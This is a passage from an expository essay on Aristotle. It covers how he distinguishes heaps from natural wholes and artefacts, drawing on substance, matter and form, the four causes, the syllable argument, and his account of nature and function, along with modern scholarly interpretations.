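# Heaps, Natural Wholes and Artefacts in Aristotle: What Makes a Thing One, and Whose Purpose a Made Thing Serves

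## The question and the ideas it rests on

A pile of sand, a house and a horse all have parts. Yet the horse seems to be one thing in a way that the pile is not, and it is unclear whether the house is more like the horse or the pile. The Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BCE) worked out much of the vocabulary philosophers use to discuss this. A heap (*sōros*) is a collection that is nothing more than its parts, like the sand. A whole (*holon*) also has many parts, but something besides the parts makes them one thing. Animals and plants are Aristotle's clearest examples of wholes.

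The house is an artefact, a material product of craft, as are a bed, a statue and a vacuum cleaner. Like the horse, it can cease to exist while its parts survive, as when a builder takes it down carefully and saves every brick. Unlike the horse, it does not assemble itself, and the shelter it gives is for somebody else. Scholars disagree about how Aristotle understood artefacts, and their disagreement depends on a few of his technical terms.

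### Substance

Aristotle's word for what exists in the primary way is *ousia*, which most translators render as "substance". A substance is a unified thing on which qualities, quantities and the like depend. In *Metaphysics* VII.1, Aristotle reaches this idea by considering ordinary verbs. Walking, sitting and being healthy are real, but there is no walking unless something walks, and the man or horse that walks does not need to belong to a further subject. A colour or a length likewise exists because something has it.

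This gives the verb "to be" an unusual structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Metaphysics* (2000) illustrates with Aristotle's own example, the word "healthy". Exercise is healthy because it produces health, a clear complexion because it is a sign of health, and a person because they have health. The three uses differ in meaning but share a word because they all refer to the health of a living body. In the same way, a horse is a being in the primary sense, and its colour is a being only because it belongs to something like a horse.

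"Substance" also has two senses in Aristotle. A horse is *a* substance, but Aristotle also looks for *the* substance *of* the horse, meaning whatever makes the horse a substance. In *Metaphysics* VII.3 he lists four candidates: the essence (what a thing is by its very nature), the universal, the genus, and the substratum, which is the subject of which we predicate everything else. He tests the substratum with a thought experiment. If we take away a thing's qualities, then its length, breadth and depth, what remains is matter with no character of its own. If being the ultimate subject were enough, this matter would be the substance of everything.

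Aristotle calls that result impossible, because a substance must be "separable" and a "this". Scholars disagree about what these terms mean, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers as plausible the interpretation that a substance must be a determinate individual that can exist on its own. The wood of a desk does not meet both requirements at once. Without the desk, it is only a quantity of wood and not a definite individual. It can count as a definite individual by being this desk, but it then depends on the form of a desk. Aristotle comes to favour essence instead, and he identifies the essence of a material thing with its form.

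Joe Sachs, who has translated the *Metaphysics* and several other works of Aristotle, argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* that the English word "substance" does not help us understand *ousia*. Part of his case is historical. By the fourth century CE, two Latin translations of *ousia* remained in use: *essentia*, built from the verb "to be", and *substantia*, which suggested a persisting substratum. Augustine thought only God could have the fullness of being in *essentia*, so he left *substantia* for created things. Boethius then used *substantia* throughout his commentaries on Aristotle, and later translators followed him. As a result, a word for a low and rather empty kind of being came to stand for what Aristotle regarded as being in the fullest sense.

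The rest of Sachs's case comes from Greek usage. In everyday speech, *ousia* meant land, houses and other lasting property, as opposed to goods that people use up. Plato used the word metaphorically when he had Socrates ask for the *ousia* of a bee, which Sachs glosses as the estate each bee inherits by being born a bee. The property sense survives in the English phrase "a man of substance". Sachs translates *ousia* as "thinghood".

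The complaint is fair as far as VII.3 goes. A reader who hears "what lies underneath" in the word "substance" will expect the answer to be matter, which Aristotle rejects. But Sachs's alternative comes with his own view that to be is to be alive and that all other being is "borrowed being", which already commits him to a position on houses and beds. "Substance" remains the usual term in the scholarly debate, and it does little harm if the reader takes it to mean a thing that exists in its own right and not a kind of stuff.

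### Matter and form

Matter is what a thing is made of, considered as able to take on a form. Form is what makes some matter the kind of thing it is. In Aristotle's stock example, a bronze statue, the bronze is the matter, the shape is the form, and the statue is the compound of the two. Scholars call such a compound "hylomorphic", from the Greek words for matter and form.

The distinction grew out of a problem about change. When something new comes into existence, it has to come from something, yet it was not there before. Aristotle answers in *Physics* I.7 that every change of this kind involves three things: a subject, the absence of a certain shape, and the shape. When a sculptor makes a bronze statue, the subject is the bronze, which lasts through the whole process while the shape replaces the shapelessness. The sculptor therefore makes the statue by putting that shape into the bronze,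 but does not make the bronze, which already existed, or the shape as such.

We also name the product after its form, not its matter. In an example from the seventh book of the *Metaphysics*, a statue made of gold is "golden", not simply "gold", because the gold existed before the statue did.

The example of the statue can mislead, because a statue's form is little more than its outline. A full-size plaster model of a house could have the same outline as the house but would not keep the rain off anyone, and the form of a house has more to do with being a shelter than with its shape. An animal's form is even further from its outward shape, because Aristotle takes the form of a living thing to be its soul. By "soul" he means whatever it is about a body of a certain kind that makes it alive, not a separate being inside it.

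Matter is a relative term. Bronze is the matter of the statue, but it also has matter and form of its own, since it is copper and tin combined in a certain ratio. Not every matter can take every form. In *Metaphysics* VIII.4, Aristotle remarks that a craftsman can make the same wood into a chest or a bed, but that no craftsman could make a saw out of wool. The choice of matter is less restricted for a statue, which can be made of bronze, stone or gold.

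Aristotle links matter with potentiality, what a thing is able to be, and form with actuality, what it is. He writes that people who define a house as stones, bricks and timbers are describing the potential house, while those who define it as "a receptacle to shelter chattels and living beings" are describing the actual one. On this view, the materials are potentially what the form makes them actually, so the matter and form of a finished house are not two items that need a third to join them.

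### The four causes of a house

Aristotle thought that we know a thing only when we know why it is so, and that the question "why?" has more than one kind of answer. His word *aitia*, traditionally translated as "cause", is closer to "explanation". In *Physics* II.3 he distinguishes four kinds and gives a different example for nearly every one, but a single house can illustrate all four.

The bricks and beams are what later writers called the material cause of the house, meaning what it was made from and still contains. The formal cause is what it is to be a house, which a correct definition gives as a shelter for belongings and living beings. The efficient cause is the source of the change. Aristotle puts the art of building before the builder here, because a man builds as a builder, and a builder builds by virtue of that art. The final cause is the end (*telos*) for which the house exists,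 which is to shelter people and goods.

The four causes can overlap. A house's formal and final causes are nearly the same, since saying what a house is requires saying what it is for. Aristotle makes the point cautiously in VII.17, where he writes that the essence is in some cases the end, "perhaps in the case of a house or a bed". The efficient cause is also closely related to the form. A builder who knows the craft has the form of the house in mind before the house exists, and Aristotle says that the craft of building *is* the form of the house, present in the builder's soul. When the work goes well, the same form is later present in the bricks.

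In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that the soul of a living thing is a cause in three of the four ways: it is the form of the living body, the source of its changes, and the end that the body serves. All three coincide in the animal itself. In a house, by contrast, two of them depend on people, because the builder started the work and the occupants wanted shelter. Aristotle also defines a nature as a source of change and rest inside the thing it belongs to, and a house, considered as a house, has no such source.

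Philosophers now mark part of this contrast by calling purposes intrinsic or extrinsic. A purpose is intrinsic if a thing has it because of what the thing is, regardless of what anyone wants from it, and extrinsic if the thing has it only because a maker or user gives it that purpose. The claim that every artefact's purpose is extrinsic needs an argument, though many readers of Aristotle assume it. If being a shelter is part of what a house *is*, then the purpose belongs, in at least one sense, to the house.

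The causes also let Aristotle state the question about unity precisely. Asking why a house is a house is empty, since everything is itself. He therefore distinguishes the materials from what they amount to, and asks why these bricks and stones are a house. He answers that the essence of a house is present in them. The form is the cause of the matter being some definite thing, and this cause is the substance he was looking for. Strikingly, he uses a house as his example and then asks why this body is a man, as though the two questions were of the same type.

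### The texts and how to find a passage in them

Most of the evidence comes from the *Metaphysics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an editor of the first century CE assembled it from smaller works by Aristotle and evidently coined the title. Scholars refer to its fourteen books by Greek letter or by Roman numeral. The first two books share the letter alpha, so beta is Book III, and the later letters are also one behind the numerals.

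Four books of the *Metaphysics* matter most here. Delta (V) is a dictionary of philosophical terms, with entries on "one", "part" and "whole". Zeta (VII) is the long inquiry into substance, and Eta (VIII) sums it up and returns to what makes a thing with many parts one. Iota (X) distinguishes the ways things can be one. Outside the *Metaphysics*, the second book of the *Physics* covers nature, the four causes and the case for purpose in nature, and the second book of *On the Soul* treats the soul as the form of a living body.

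A reference such as 1041b11 gives the page (1041), column (a for left, b for right) and line (11) in the Greek text that Immanuel Bekker published in Berlin in 1831. Later editors and translators print Bekker's numbers in the margin, so the reference works for any edition. At 1041b11, in *Metaphysics* VII.17, Aristotle begins comparing a thing that is one "like a syllable" with a heap. The definition of a house as stones, bricks and timbers is at 1043a15 in the Greek of Aristotle's *Metaphysics Book 8 (H)*. Line numbers in a translation are approximate, because English word order differs from Greek.

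### Three readings of artefacts

Aristotle does not say plainly in any of these texts whether artefacts are substances. Houses, beds and statues are his favourite illustrations of matter and form, which would be odd if they had no real form. But when he lists the substances that everyone recognises, at the start of Eta, he includes simple bodies such as fire and water, plants and animals with their parts, and the heavens, but no artefacts. Two chapters later he writes that "perhaps" houses, utensils and whatever else nature has not formed are not substances, though he does not say what they are instead.

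Interpreters have filled the gap in three main ways. Some take artefacts to be aggregates, natural materials arranged in a certain way, whose purpose comes from their makers and users. Others hold that an artefact is a real whole, because its form makes its parts one thing, but that it is not a substance. A third group counts artefacts as substances of a dependent kind, unified things that depend for their existence on the people who make and use them. The aggregate reading puts the house closest to the pile of sand. The claim that artefacts are heaps belongs to that reading, and Aristotle himself never states it.

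## How Aristotle tells a heap from a whole

Aristotle never defines "heap", and he uses the word in only a few passages of the *Metaphysics*, usually to describe what a unified thing is not. We have to work out what a heap lacks from what he says about unified things, beginning with the different ways in which something can be one.

### Degrees of unity

For Aristotle, to be one is fundamentally to be indivisible, and a thing can be indivisible in one respect and divisible in another. Koslicki (2008), in *Aristotle's Refinements of Plato's Theory*, illustrates this with the syllable "ba", which is one if we count syllables and two if we count letters. A horse can likewise be one animal and many organs without contradiction, but we still need to explain why the organs make up one animal.

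In *Metaphysics* V.6, Aristotle begins with the weakest cases of unity. If a man named Coriscus happens to be musical, then Coriscus and "the musical" are one, but only by accident, because being Coriscus does not require being musical. Continuous things, such as a bundle of sticks, pieces of wood glued together, a line, and an arm or a leg, are one in a stronger way. Aristotle counts a thing as continuous if all of it moves together, so that one part cannot move while another stays still.

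This test allows for degrees. A shin is more one than a leg, because a leg can bend at the knee so that one half moves without the other. Aristotle adds that what is continuous by nature is more one than what is continuous by craft. Pieces of wood that merely touch are less one than either a shin or a leg, and he says nobody would call them one piece of wood or one body. In VIII.6, however, he lists contact among the things that can make bodies one.

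Later in the same chapter he argues that continuity is not enough. If we saw the parts of a shoe stuck together at random, we might call them one because they are continuous, but not one in the way a shoe is. For that, they must be put together so as to be a shoe and have a single form. Aristotle is introducing form here as something that makes parts one, and his example is an artefact.

Koslicki therefore classes the shoe with Socrates as a "high-level whole" and ranks the bundle of sticks lower, as a "heap". Aristotle himself does not call the bundle a heap, and the word fits a pile of sand better, because a cord holds the bundle together.

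In *Metaphysics* X.1, Aristotle returns to this subject. He says that a whole with a definite shape and form is one to a higher degree than something merely continuous, especially if it is a whole by nature rather than by force, like things held together with glue, nails or cords. He adds that the natural whole has the cause of its continuity in itself.

Aristotle therefore grades things on two scales. The first is how strongly a thing is unified, from contact through binding and continuity to a single form. The second is whether the cause of its unity lies inside or outside it. An animal ranks highest on both. A shoe ranks high on the first, because it has one form, but low on the second, because a shoemaker's stitches hold it together. Aristotle does not say how to combine the two rankings, which is one reason scholars can cite the same chapters for different views of artefacts.

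### Wholes and totals

*Metaphysics* V.26 contains a simpler test. Aristotle calls a quantity a total (*pan*) if it stays the same when its parts change places, and a whole (*holon*) if it does not. Water is a total because it is the same water after we stir it. Aristotle says a few things are both, such as a cloak or a piece of wax, because folding the cloak or kneading the wax changes its shape but not its nature.

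A pile of sand seems to belong with the water, since we can rake it over thoroughly and still have the same sand in a pile. But Aristotle does not mention heaps in this chapter, and the comparison needs some care. Koslicki takes totals to be Aristotle's equivalent of what modern logicians call sums. In the standard theory, any objects at all have a sum, however far apart they are. Pfeiffer, in *Aristotle on the Cause of Unity*, points out that the parts of an Aristotelian heap must at least touch, so his left arm and the moon have a sum but are not a heap.

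Aristotle also says in V.26 that a whole is missing none of the parts it should naturally have. This standard does not apply to sand or water. The next chapter, on the word "mutilated", illustrates the difference. A cup that has lost its handle is mutilated but still a cup, whereas water that has lost a spoonful is just less water. On Koslicki's reading, a whole in this sense is a complete specimen of its kind, and which parts it needs depends on the characteristic activity of that kind.

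In V.26, after describing wholes that consist of several parts, Aristotle writes that those which are wholes by nature are so to a higher degree than those which are wholes by craft. This implies that products of craft are still wholes, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that he regarded them as heaps in the strict sense. The passage is limited evidence, though, because Book V is a dictionary that records how people use words, and being a whole in one of these senses does not make something a substance.

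### The syllable argument

At the end of *Metaphysics* VII.17 (1041b11–33), Aristotle argues that a whole contains something besides its parts. He has just asked why certain bricks and stones are a house, and he now asks the same kind of question about a syllable. The example suits him because the Greek word *stoicheion* means both "letter" and "element".

Aristotle took the example of the syllable from Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates considers the first syllable of his own name, SO, and asks whether it is the two letters or a single form that results from combining them. If it is the letters, nobody can know the syllable without knowing each of them. If it is a single form with no parts, it is as simple as a letter and just as hard to explain. The dilemma works because Socrates persuades Theaetetus that a whole is the same as all of its parts. Aristotle need not accept this, because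 he distinguishes wholes from totals. He can say that the syllable has letters as its parts and is also something more.

Aristotle argues that a syllable is not the same thing as its letters. If we put the letters B and A on two wooden tiles and then pull the tiles apart, the syllable BA no longer exists, but B and A both do. He says the same of flesh, which ceases to exist when it breaks down into fire and earth, although the fire and earth remain. He had argued similarly in the *Topics* that you can have all the parts of a house without having the house.

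So the syllable must include something, X, besides its two letters. Aristotle considers whether X is itself an element or consists of elements.

Suppose X is an element, like a third tile. We now have B, A and X, but three tiles can lie scattered on a table as easily as two, so something must make these three into a syllable. If that is a fourth tile, we face the same question about all four, and we will face it again however many tiles we add.

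Suppose instead that X consists of elements. It must have more than one, because with only one it would just be that element, and we have already seen that another element does not help. But if X consists of P and Q, we need to know what makes P and Q one thing, which is the question we started with about B and A.

Aristotle concludes that X is neither an element nor something composed of elements. It is the cause of these letters being a syllable, and of this fire and earth being flesh. He calls it the substance of the thing and a "principle". An element, by contrast, is something that a thing divides into and that is present in it as matter.

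The reasoning does not depend on ancient physics. Johnston (2006), in *Hylomorphism*, gives the example of a model aeroplane. The glue that holds the wings to the fuselage is itself a part of the model, like the wings and the tail. It counts as a part only because it is bonded to the other parts in a certain pattern, and that pattern is not a further part.

### A form, or only an arrangement?

The syllable argument works by elimination, so it shows what X is not, but it does not show that X is anything as impressive as a soul. For the syllable BA, something as modest as the order of the letters seems to meet all the argument's requirements, since the fact that B comes before A is not a third letter.

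In the first book of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle reports that the early atomists Leucippus and Democritus explained the differences between things by the shape, order and position of their atoms. He illustrates their view with letters, saying that A differs from N in shape and AN from NA in order. An atomist could therefore accept that a syllable is more than its letters, but insist that the only extra thing is their arrangement.

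A pile of sand also has an arrangement at every moment, so arrangement alone cannot separate wholes from heaps. The test in V.26 suggests a better answer, that a whole has an arrangement it cannot lose without ceasing to exist. But this does not quite solve the problem, because we could define a thing as "this sand in exactly this arrangement", and it would cease to exist as soon as somebody kicked the pile. We still need a reason to count BA, but not the sand defined this way, as a real unity. The syllable argument gives no such reason, because Aristotle assumes from the outset that his subject is one "not like a heap but like a syllable".

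In *Metaphysics* VIII.2, Aristotle lists ways in which materials come to be something definite. Honey-water is made by blending, a bundle by tying, a book by gluing and a box by nailing. A threshold differs from a lintel only in position, since the same beam could be either. Aristotle accepts that these differences explain what the things are, but he says that none of them is substance, only analogous to it. An arrangement can therefore be the "something else" in a whole without being a form in the full sense.

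The account of a house also includes its purpose, which is to give shelter. Houses come in many layouts, but people can shelter in all the successful ones. The purpose also gives us a reason to treat the house differently from the oddly specified sand, whose exact arrangement serves no purpose. Arrangement is even less adequate for living things, since a body has almost the same layout just after death as just before. Aristotle looks instead to what the parts do in a living animal.

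The last lines of VII.17 also limit what the argument can establish about artefacts. Aristotle writes there that some things are not substances, and that the things that are substances have come together in accordance with nature. His main example, the syllable, is not a natural substance. So the argument can show that a house is more than its bricks without showing that it is a substance.

### Is the form another part?

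Aristotle denies that the form is an element, but it is less clear whether he denies that it is a part. Koslicki argues that it is a part. She relies on *Metaphysics* V.25, where Aristotle lists the senses of "part" and, under a single sense, counts both the bronze and "the characteristic angle" as parts of a bronze cube. On her reading, the form of a house is a part of it in the same sense as the bricks and timbers.

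This need not be the mistake that the syllable argument exposes, if by "element" Aristotle means a material part. The argument then rules out one more brick or letter, but leaves room for a different kind of part that does not itself need binding to the rest. Pfeiffer (2021), in *What is Matter in Aristotle’s Hylomorphism?*, agrees that the argument concerns material constituents, but does not conclude that the form is a part.

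Other scholars have rejected Koslicki's view. Galluzzo (2018), in *Are Matter and Form Parts?*, disputes the claims that the form is a proper part (a part that is not the whole thing) and that "part" has only one sense. The article *Do Substances Have Formal Parts?* objects that her argument fails once we distinguish substances from accidental unities. Panayides (2022), in *The Dispute over the Part-Whole Puzzle in Aristotelian Hylomorphism and Ackrill's Problem*, calls the question one of the unresolved issues in Aristotle's theory of matter and form.

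Koslicki herself raises two difficulties. First, Aristotle calls an individual man part of the human species and the species part of the genus animal, but he also calls the genus part of the definition of man. If the definition is the form, and the form is part of Socrates, then Socrates and animal are parts of each other. Second, a form with parts would itself need something to make it one. She thinks this may be the central problem for Aristotle's whole account of parts.

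A phrase in VIII.6 also seems to weigh against Koslicki's reading. Aristotle says there that a whole is something besides its parts. If the form is one of the parts, a whole is something besides only its material parts. Koslicki can say that he means "material parts", and the context allows it, but she then has to take "part" more narrowly there than in V.25. The dispute matters less than it might seem for the difference between heaps and wholes, because both sides agree that a whole has a form that unites its materials and that a heap does not.

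### The parts of a substance

Aristotle compares some of the things his contemporaries regarded as obvious substances to heaps. Early in Hugh Tredennick's translation of Aristotle's *Metaphysics Book 7* (1933), the list of what people call substances includes the parts of animals and bodies such as fire and water, much like the list at the start of Book VIII. By VII.16 Aristotle has changed his mind about most of this list, or at least stopped deferring to common opinion. He says that the parts of animals and the elements are only potentialities, and that none of the elements is one thing. They are "like a heap" until something works them up and a unity comes to be from them. The Greek verb he uses for working them up also means to ripen, cook or digest.

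Water has no grains to count, but Pfeiffer explains that it is like a heap because nothing in it determines how many things it is. The same water can be one glassful or twenty tablespoonfuls. Similarly, a smith can melt down a bronze ring and make two smaller rings from it, and nothing in the bronze determines whether it is one ring or two. Masses such as water and bronze, like piles, have no principle of unity of their own.

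Pfeiffer thinks that anything with a form must have several material parts, since otherwise the form would have nothing to unite. The philosopher David Bostock objects that a bronze ring seems to have only one, the bronze. Pfeiffer's solution also answers this objection, because if the bronze is itself a sort of plurality, the ring is no exception. The solution fits VII.16 well but goes a little beyond the text, because Aristotle says only that the elements are *like* a heap. Fire and earth also have natural movements, up and down, which a pile of bricks as such lacks. Pfeiffer answers that a natural movement does not give a portion of fire a form that makes it one individual.

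Aristotle maintains that the parts of an animal exist only potentially as long as the animal is one and continuous by nature. He admits that some cases make the parts look actual. A hand seems much more definite than a quantity of water, and some insects go on living after being cut in two, as if each half had already been an animal.

The rule behind this, from VII.13, is that no substance consists of substances present in it in actuality. Two things that are actually two can never be actually one, though they can be one if they are only potentially two. Aristotle's example is a line, whose two halves are in it only potentially until it is divided. An actual part is a complete thing in its own right inside the whole, while a potential part could become such a thing only by separation. Aristotle credits Democritus with seeing that two things cannot become one, although Democritus concluded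 that only the atoms are substances.

Pfeiffer uses an orchestra to show what the rule excludes. A single explanation accounts for why these musicians make up one orchestra. But the orchestra is not a substance, because each musician is already a human being, with an essence that has nothing to do with the orchestra. A central question for those who say artefacts are wholes but not substances is whether a brick in a house is more like a musician or more like half a line.

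Pfeiffer considers a relaxed and a strict interpretation of the rule. On the relaxed interpretation, each of the materials may have an essence of its own, as long as they are not already a substance *together*. A single brick can then be a definite thing, even though the bricks and timbers as a group are not. On the strict interpretation, none of the materials can have an essence. Only living things would then have forms in the full sense, and everything else, including artefacts, would be a collection of related parts. The example of the line supports the strict interpretation, because Aristotle denies that either half is actual, not just that the pair is.

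### The cause of unity in VIII.6

Aristotle ends VII.13 with an unsolved puzzle. If a substance has no substances in it, it seems to have no parts that a definition could mention, yet he thinks substances are what we define most strictly. He returns to the problem in VIII.6, where he asks what makes something one when it has several parts and is not like a heap.

His opponents in this chapter are followers of Plato who define man as "two-footed animal" and believe in Forms that exist separately from the things around us, including one for Animal and another for Two-footed. Aristotle objects that each man will then exist by sharing in two Forms, and will be two things instead of one. Saying that the two "participate" in each other, or have a "communion", does not help, because nobody can say what this bond is or what causes it.

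Aristotle thinks his own theory removes the difficulty of explaining what makes a thing one. Suppose the word "cloak" meant "round bronze". He says the roundness and the bronze are one because the roundness is the form and the bronze is the matter, and form is related to matter as actual to potential. Apart from the craftsman who made the sphere, nothing else causes the potential sphere to be an actual one.

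Readers have found this answer too quick. Aristotle had argued in VII.4 that a pale man is not one thing in the strict sense, since being pale is one thing and being a man is another, and the same problem seems to arise for round bronze. Keeling (2012), in *Unity in Aristotle's Metaphysics H 6*, reports that there is virtually no agreement on any of the chapter's major issues, including its subject. Verity Harte thinks the chapter is mainly about how a form can be one, while David Charles and Mary Louise Gill think it is mainly about compounds of form and matter. Keeling argues that Aristotle means to solve both problems in the same way. In Keeling's view, matter and form are correlatives, each of which is what it is in relation to the other, so they need no third thing to join them.

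The most important disagreement for heaps and wholes is about what happens to the matter. If an animal's matter survives as a thing in its own right, the animal seems to contain a second thing, contrary to the rule in VII.13. Many interpreters therefore deny that matter survives as an ingredient. According to Pfeiffer, Gill holds that it survives only as a property of the whole. On such a view, flesh might have some of the properties of earth without containing any earth. Theodore Scaltsas and Anna Marmodoro go further and treat form and matter as abstractions from a compound that is one to begin with.

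Pfeiffer defends the survival of matter. He points out that the syllable argument depends on the letters being able to exist without the syllable. If B and A were already a syllable by themselves, there would be nothing for a form to explain. He avoids the conclusion that the animal contains a second substance by denying that the matter is a single thing. Without the form, it is only a heap, and a heap has no essence that could conflict with the essence of the whole. He also thinks that Aristotle shows in VII.17 that the cause of unity is not a material part, but leaves the question of how it unites the parts to VIII.6.

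Michael Loux raises a problem for views like this. Socrates has the capacity to become tanned, and his matter has the capacity to be Socrates. If both are just capacities that something exercises, why is a tanned Socrates only an accidental unity, while Socrates himself is a substance? Pfeiffer replies that Socrates is already a human being before he gets a tan, whereas his matter is not already some other substance, and its essence is only the capacity to make up a human being.

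The syllable argument gives Pfeiffer good evidence that some matter can exist apart from the whole. It is weaker evidence about matter *inside* the whole, because letters that survive separation may have been only potentially separate things beforehand. Pfeiffer takes no position on parts such as a hand, which Aristotle says is a hand only in name once it is cut off. Pfeiffer claims only that matter at some level, such as flesh, can outlast the animal.

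Pfeiffer acknowledges that his account also works less well for artefacts than for animals. Wood has the capacity to be a bed, but it is doubtful that this capacity comes from what wood essentially is. The same wood could have become a chest, so to explain why it became a bed we have to mention the carpenter's decision. The matter of a human being, by contrast, can develop only into a human being, and in the right conditions it does so without anyone's decision.

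## What natural things have of their own: an inner source of change and an end

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle bases his definition of nature on the kind of difference there is between an embryo, which develops from within, and wood, which needs a carpenter to shape it.

### An inner source of change

Aristotle begins *Physics* II.1 with a list of things that exist by nature: animals and their parts, plants, and the simple bodies earth, fire, air and water. Each has in itself a source of change and rest. Change here includes movement from place to place, growth, shrinkage and alteration in quality. A bed or a cloak has such a source only through the material it happens to consist of, not insofar as it is a bed or a cloak.

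A wooden bed falls if you push it out of a window and rots if you leave it in the rain for long enough. A log would do the same. The bed falls because it is heavy and rots because it is wood, and nothing it does by itself depends on its being a bed.

Aristotle adds that the source must belong to the thing because of what the thing is, and not by coincidence. A doctor who cures himself has the cause of his recovery inside him, but only by coincidence, because being a patient does not give anyone medical skill. Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, explains that it is not enough for the source to be inside the thing, or else the Trojan horse would be a natural being.

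The definition concerns what a thing has once it exists, which Papandreou argues matters more than how it came about. An olive tree that a farmer plants and tends still has its own inner source of change. A swallow makes its nest by nature, but the nest, as a nest, has no such source. Self-moving machines are harder to classify. Papandreou thinks that separating what a thing has from how it came about also lets Aristotle take seriously the story in Plato's *Timaeus*, in which a divine craftsman makes the whole cosmos. In that story, horses would still be natural things, because each would have its own source of change.

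In *Physics* VIII, Aristotle says that animals move themselves only from place to place, and not even that in the strict sense. Growth, breathing and digestion depend on the surroundings and on what enters the body, and they continue while the animal is asleep. On the usual interpretation, even walking depends on an outside object that the animal desires. This seems to make a horse more like a bed. Papandreou replies that Aristotle means only that no animal starts moving without some earlier change. Given the right circumstances, a horse can still originate a movement from within, which a bed cannot do.

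In II.1 Aristotle also says that everything with a nature is a substance. He does not say that only things with a nature are substances, so the chapter does not settle whether a bed is a substance.

### Antiphon's bed

The Greek thinker Antiphon argued that if somebody buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. He concluded that the wood is the bed's real nature and that the carpenter's arrangement is only an incidental attribute of the wood, which was there throughout the making of the bed.

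By the same reasoning, if wood stands to earth as the bed stands to wood, then earth is the nature of the wood. Aristotle reports that some earlier philosophers reasoned this way and took earth, fire, air or water, or several of them, to be the whole of substance. They took everything else to be a passing condition of these materials. On this view, a horse is not a thing in its own right, just as the bed was not for Antiphon.

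Aristotle accepts that matter is a thing's nature in one sense, but argues that form is its nature more than matter is. We do not call timber a work of art while it is only potentially a bed. Similarly, what is only potentially flesh does not yet have the nature of flesh. He adds that growth leads towards a form, and that we call this process "nature" because of where it leads, not where it starts.

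Aristotle's best reply to Antiphon uses Antiphon's own test. A bed does not come from a bed, which is why people say that its shape is not its nature. But a human being does come from a human being, so by the same test the human form is a human being's nature.

This works well against the claim that a horse is only earth in a certain condition. It does not support a similar conclusion about the bed, because Aristotle accepts the result of the test there and does not say whether the arrangement of the wood is more than an incidental attribute. Anyone who regards artefacts as aggregates can therefore cite the passage in support. An opponent can answer that the test shows only that a bed's form is not a *nature*, so the bed may still have another sort of form.

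### If shipbuilding were in the wood

Having an inner source of change is not obviously the same as having an end. In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle considers his opponents' view that everything in nature happens as rain does. Vapour rises, cools and comes down as water, and the corn grows as a result, but it does not rain in order to make the corn grow. On this view, an animal's front teeth may come up sharp and its back teeth broad by the same sort of necessity. Animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, and the rest died out, as Empedocles said his oxen with human faces did.

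Aristotle answers that teeth always or usually come up in this way, and that coincidences do not happen so regularly. If everything is either a coincidence or for an end, teeth must be for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on Aristotle raises two objections. First, these are not the only two possibilities, since a heart makes a noise with every beat but does not beat in order to make it. Second, Aristotle himself holds that bile is regularly yellow for no purpose. The entry suggests that he may already be assuming that nature has ends, and arguing only that regular events are good candidates for having them.

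He also argues from animal behaviour. Spiders make webs and swallows make nests without craft, inquiry or deliberation, yet the webs and nests are clearly for something. He extends the argument to plants, whose leaves shade the fruit and whose roots grow down because nourishment is below.

A third argument compares nature with craft. Builders lay the foundations for the sake of the walls and raise the walls for the sake of the roof. Aristotle says that if nature produced houses, they would come about in the same order. He concludes that since the steps in craft are for the sake of an end, so are the steps in natural growth. Failures also support the comparison. A doctor who pours out the wrong dose has made a mistake only because he was trying to give the right one, and Aristotle regards deformed animals as failures of the same kind.

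Aristotle thinks it absurd to deny that a tree's growth has a purpose just because we do not see anyone deliberating. He remarks that "Art does not deliberate", and an experienced shipbuilder does not have to work out afresh how to fit one plank to the next. If the craft of shipbuilding were in the timber, the timber would turn into the same ship by nature. Craft and nature therefore both have ends, and differ in whether the process starts outside the material or within it.

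Aristotle then says that a doctor doctoring himself best illustrates nature, although in II.1 he used the same example to show what nature is not. The two uses are compatible. The doctor resembles a natural thing because he is both the cause of the change and the thing that changes. He differs from it because he only happens to have both the skill and the illness, whereas an oak does not just happen to have the capacity to grow as oaks do.

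### How an end makes parts into one thing

An inner source of change is not enough to make something a whole. Fire has one, since it rises by nature, yet Aristotle compares the elements to a heap in *Metaphysics* VII.16. Besides such a source, an animal has different parts that work towards a single end.

In *Meteorology* IV.12, Aristotle writes that a thing's function determines what it is. An eye is really an eye when it can see. A dead or stone eye is an eye in name only, and a wooden saw is no more a saw than one in a picture. He says the same about a dead man's hand, and the reasoning also applies to a severed hand, which may keep its shape for a while but can no longer grip.

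The function here is an ability, which a thing can have without using it. In *On the Soul* II.1, Aristotle distinguishes having knowledge from actively thinking about what one knows, and he compares the soul to having knowledge. So a sleeping animal is still alive and its closed eyes are still eyes, just as a saw hanging on the wall is still a saw.

In the same chapter, Aristotle imagines an axe as a natural body. Being an axe would then be its soul, and if it lost this it would no longer be an axe, except in name. He also imagines an eye as an animal. Its soul would be sight, because sight is what makes an eye an eye. He adds that sight is related to the eye as the whole capacity for perception is related to the whole body that can perceive.

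The parts of an animal depend on the whole. In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle says that when the soul departs, none of the parts remain what they were. He later explains that each tool and each organ is for some particular action, while the whole body is for a more complete activity, the life of the animal. A lion's teeth tear meat so that its stomach can digest it, and digestion nourishes the whole lion, teeth included. We cannot fully say what the teeth are for without mentioning the life they help to sustain. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry accordingly derives the unity of the body from its having a single end.

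A hand is therefore unlike a musician in an orchestra, who is still a human being after leaving it. Arrangement also matters, because the parts of an animal could not do their work unless they were in roughly the right places.

Making the parts so dependent creates a difficulty that the philosopher J. L. Ackrill made well known. The bronze of a statue can exist before and after the statue. But if a body without a soul is a body in name only, the living body cannot be matter that existed first and later became alive. Pfeiffer looks for matter at a lower level, claiming that flesh can outlast the animal. In *Meteorology* IV.12, however, Aristotle says that flesh too has a function, though a less obvious one than the tongue's, and is not flesh in every condition. If dead flesh is flesh in name only, the matter that survives must be simpler than flesh.

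### Why function does not separate organisms from tools

All these passages treat tools and organs alike. Aristotle relies on saws, flutes and axes to explain hands and eyes, and he could hardly do so if only living things had functions. In the *Meteorology* he says that heat and cold are enough to produce copper or flesh, but that nobody would think them enough to produce a saw or a box. He then says the same about a head, a hand and a foot. The difference he mentions is that craft produces the saw, while nature "or some other cause" produces the hand.

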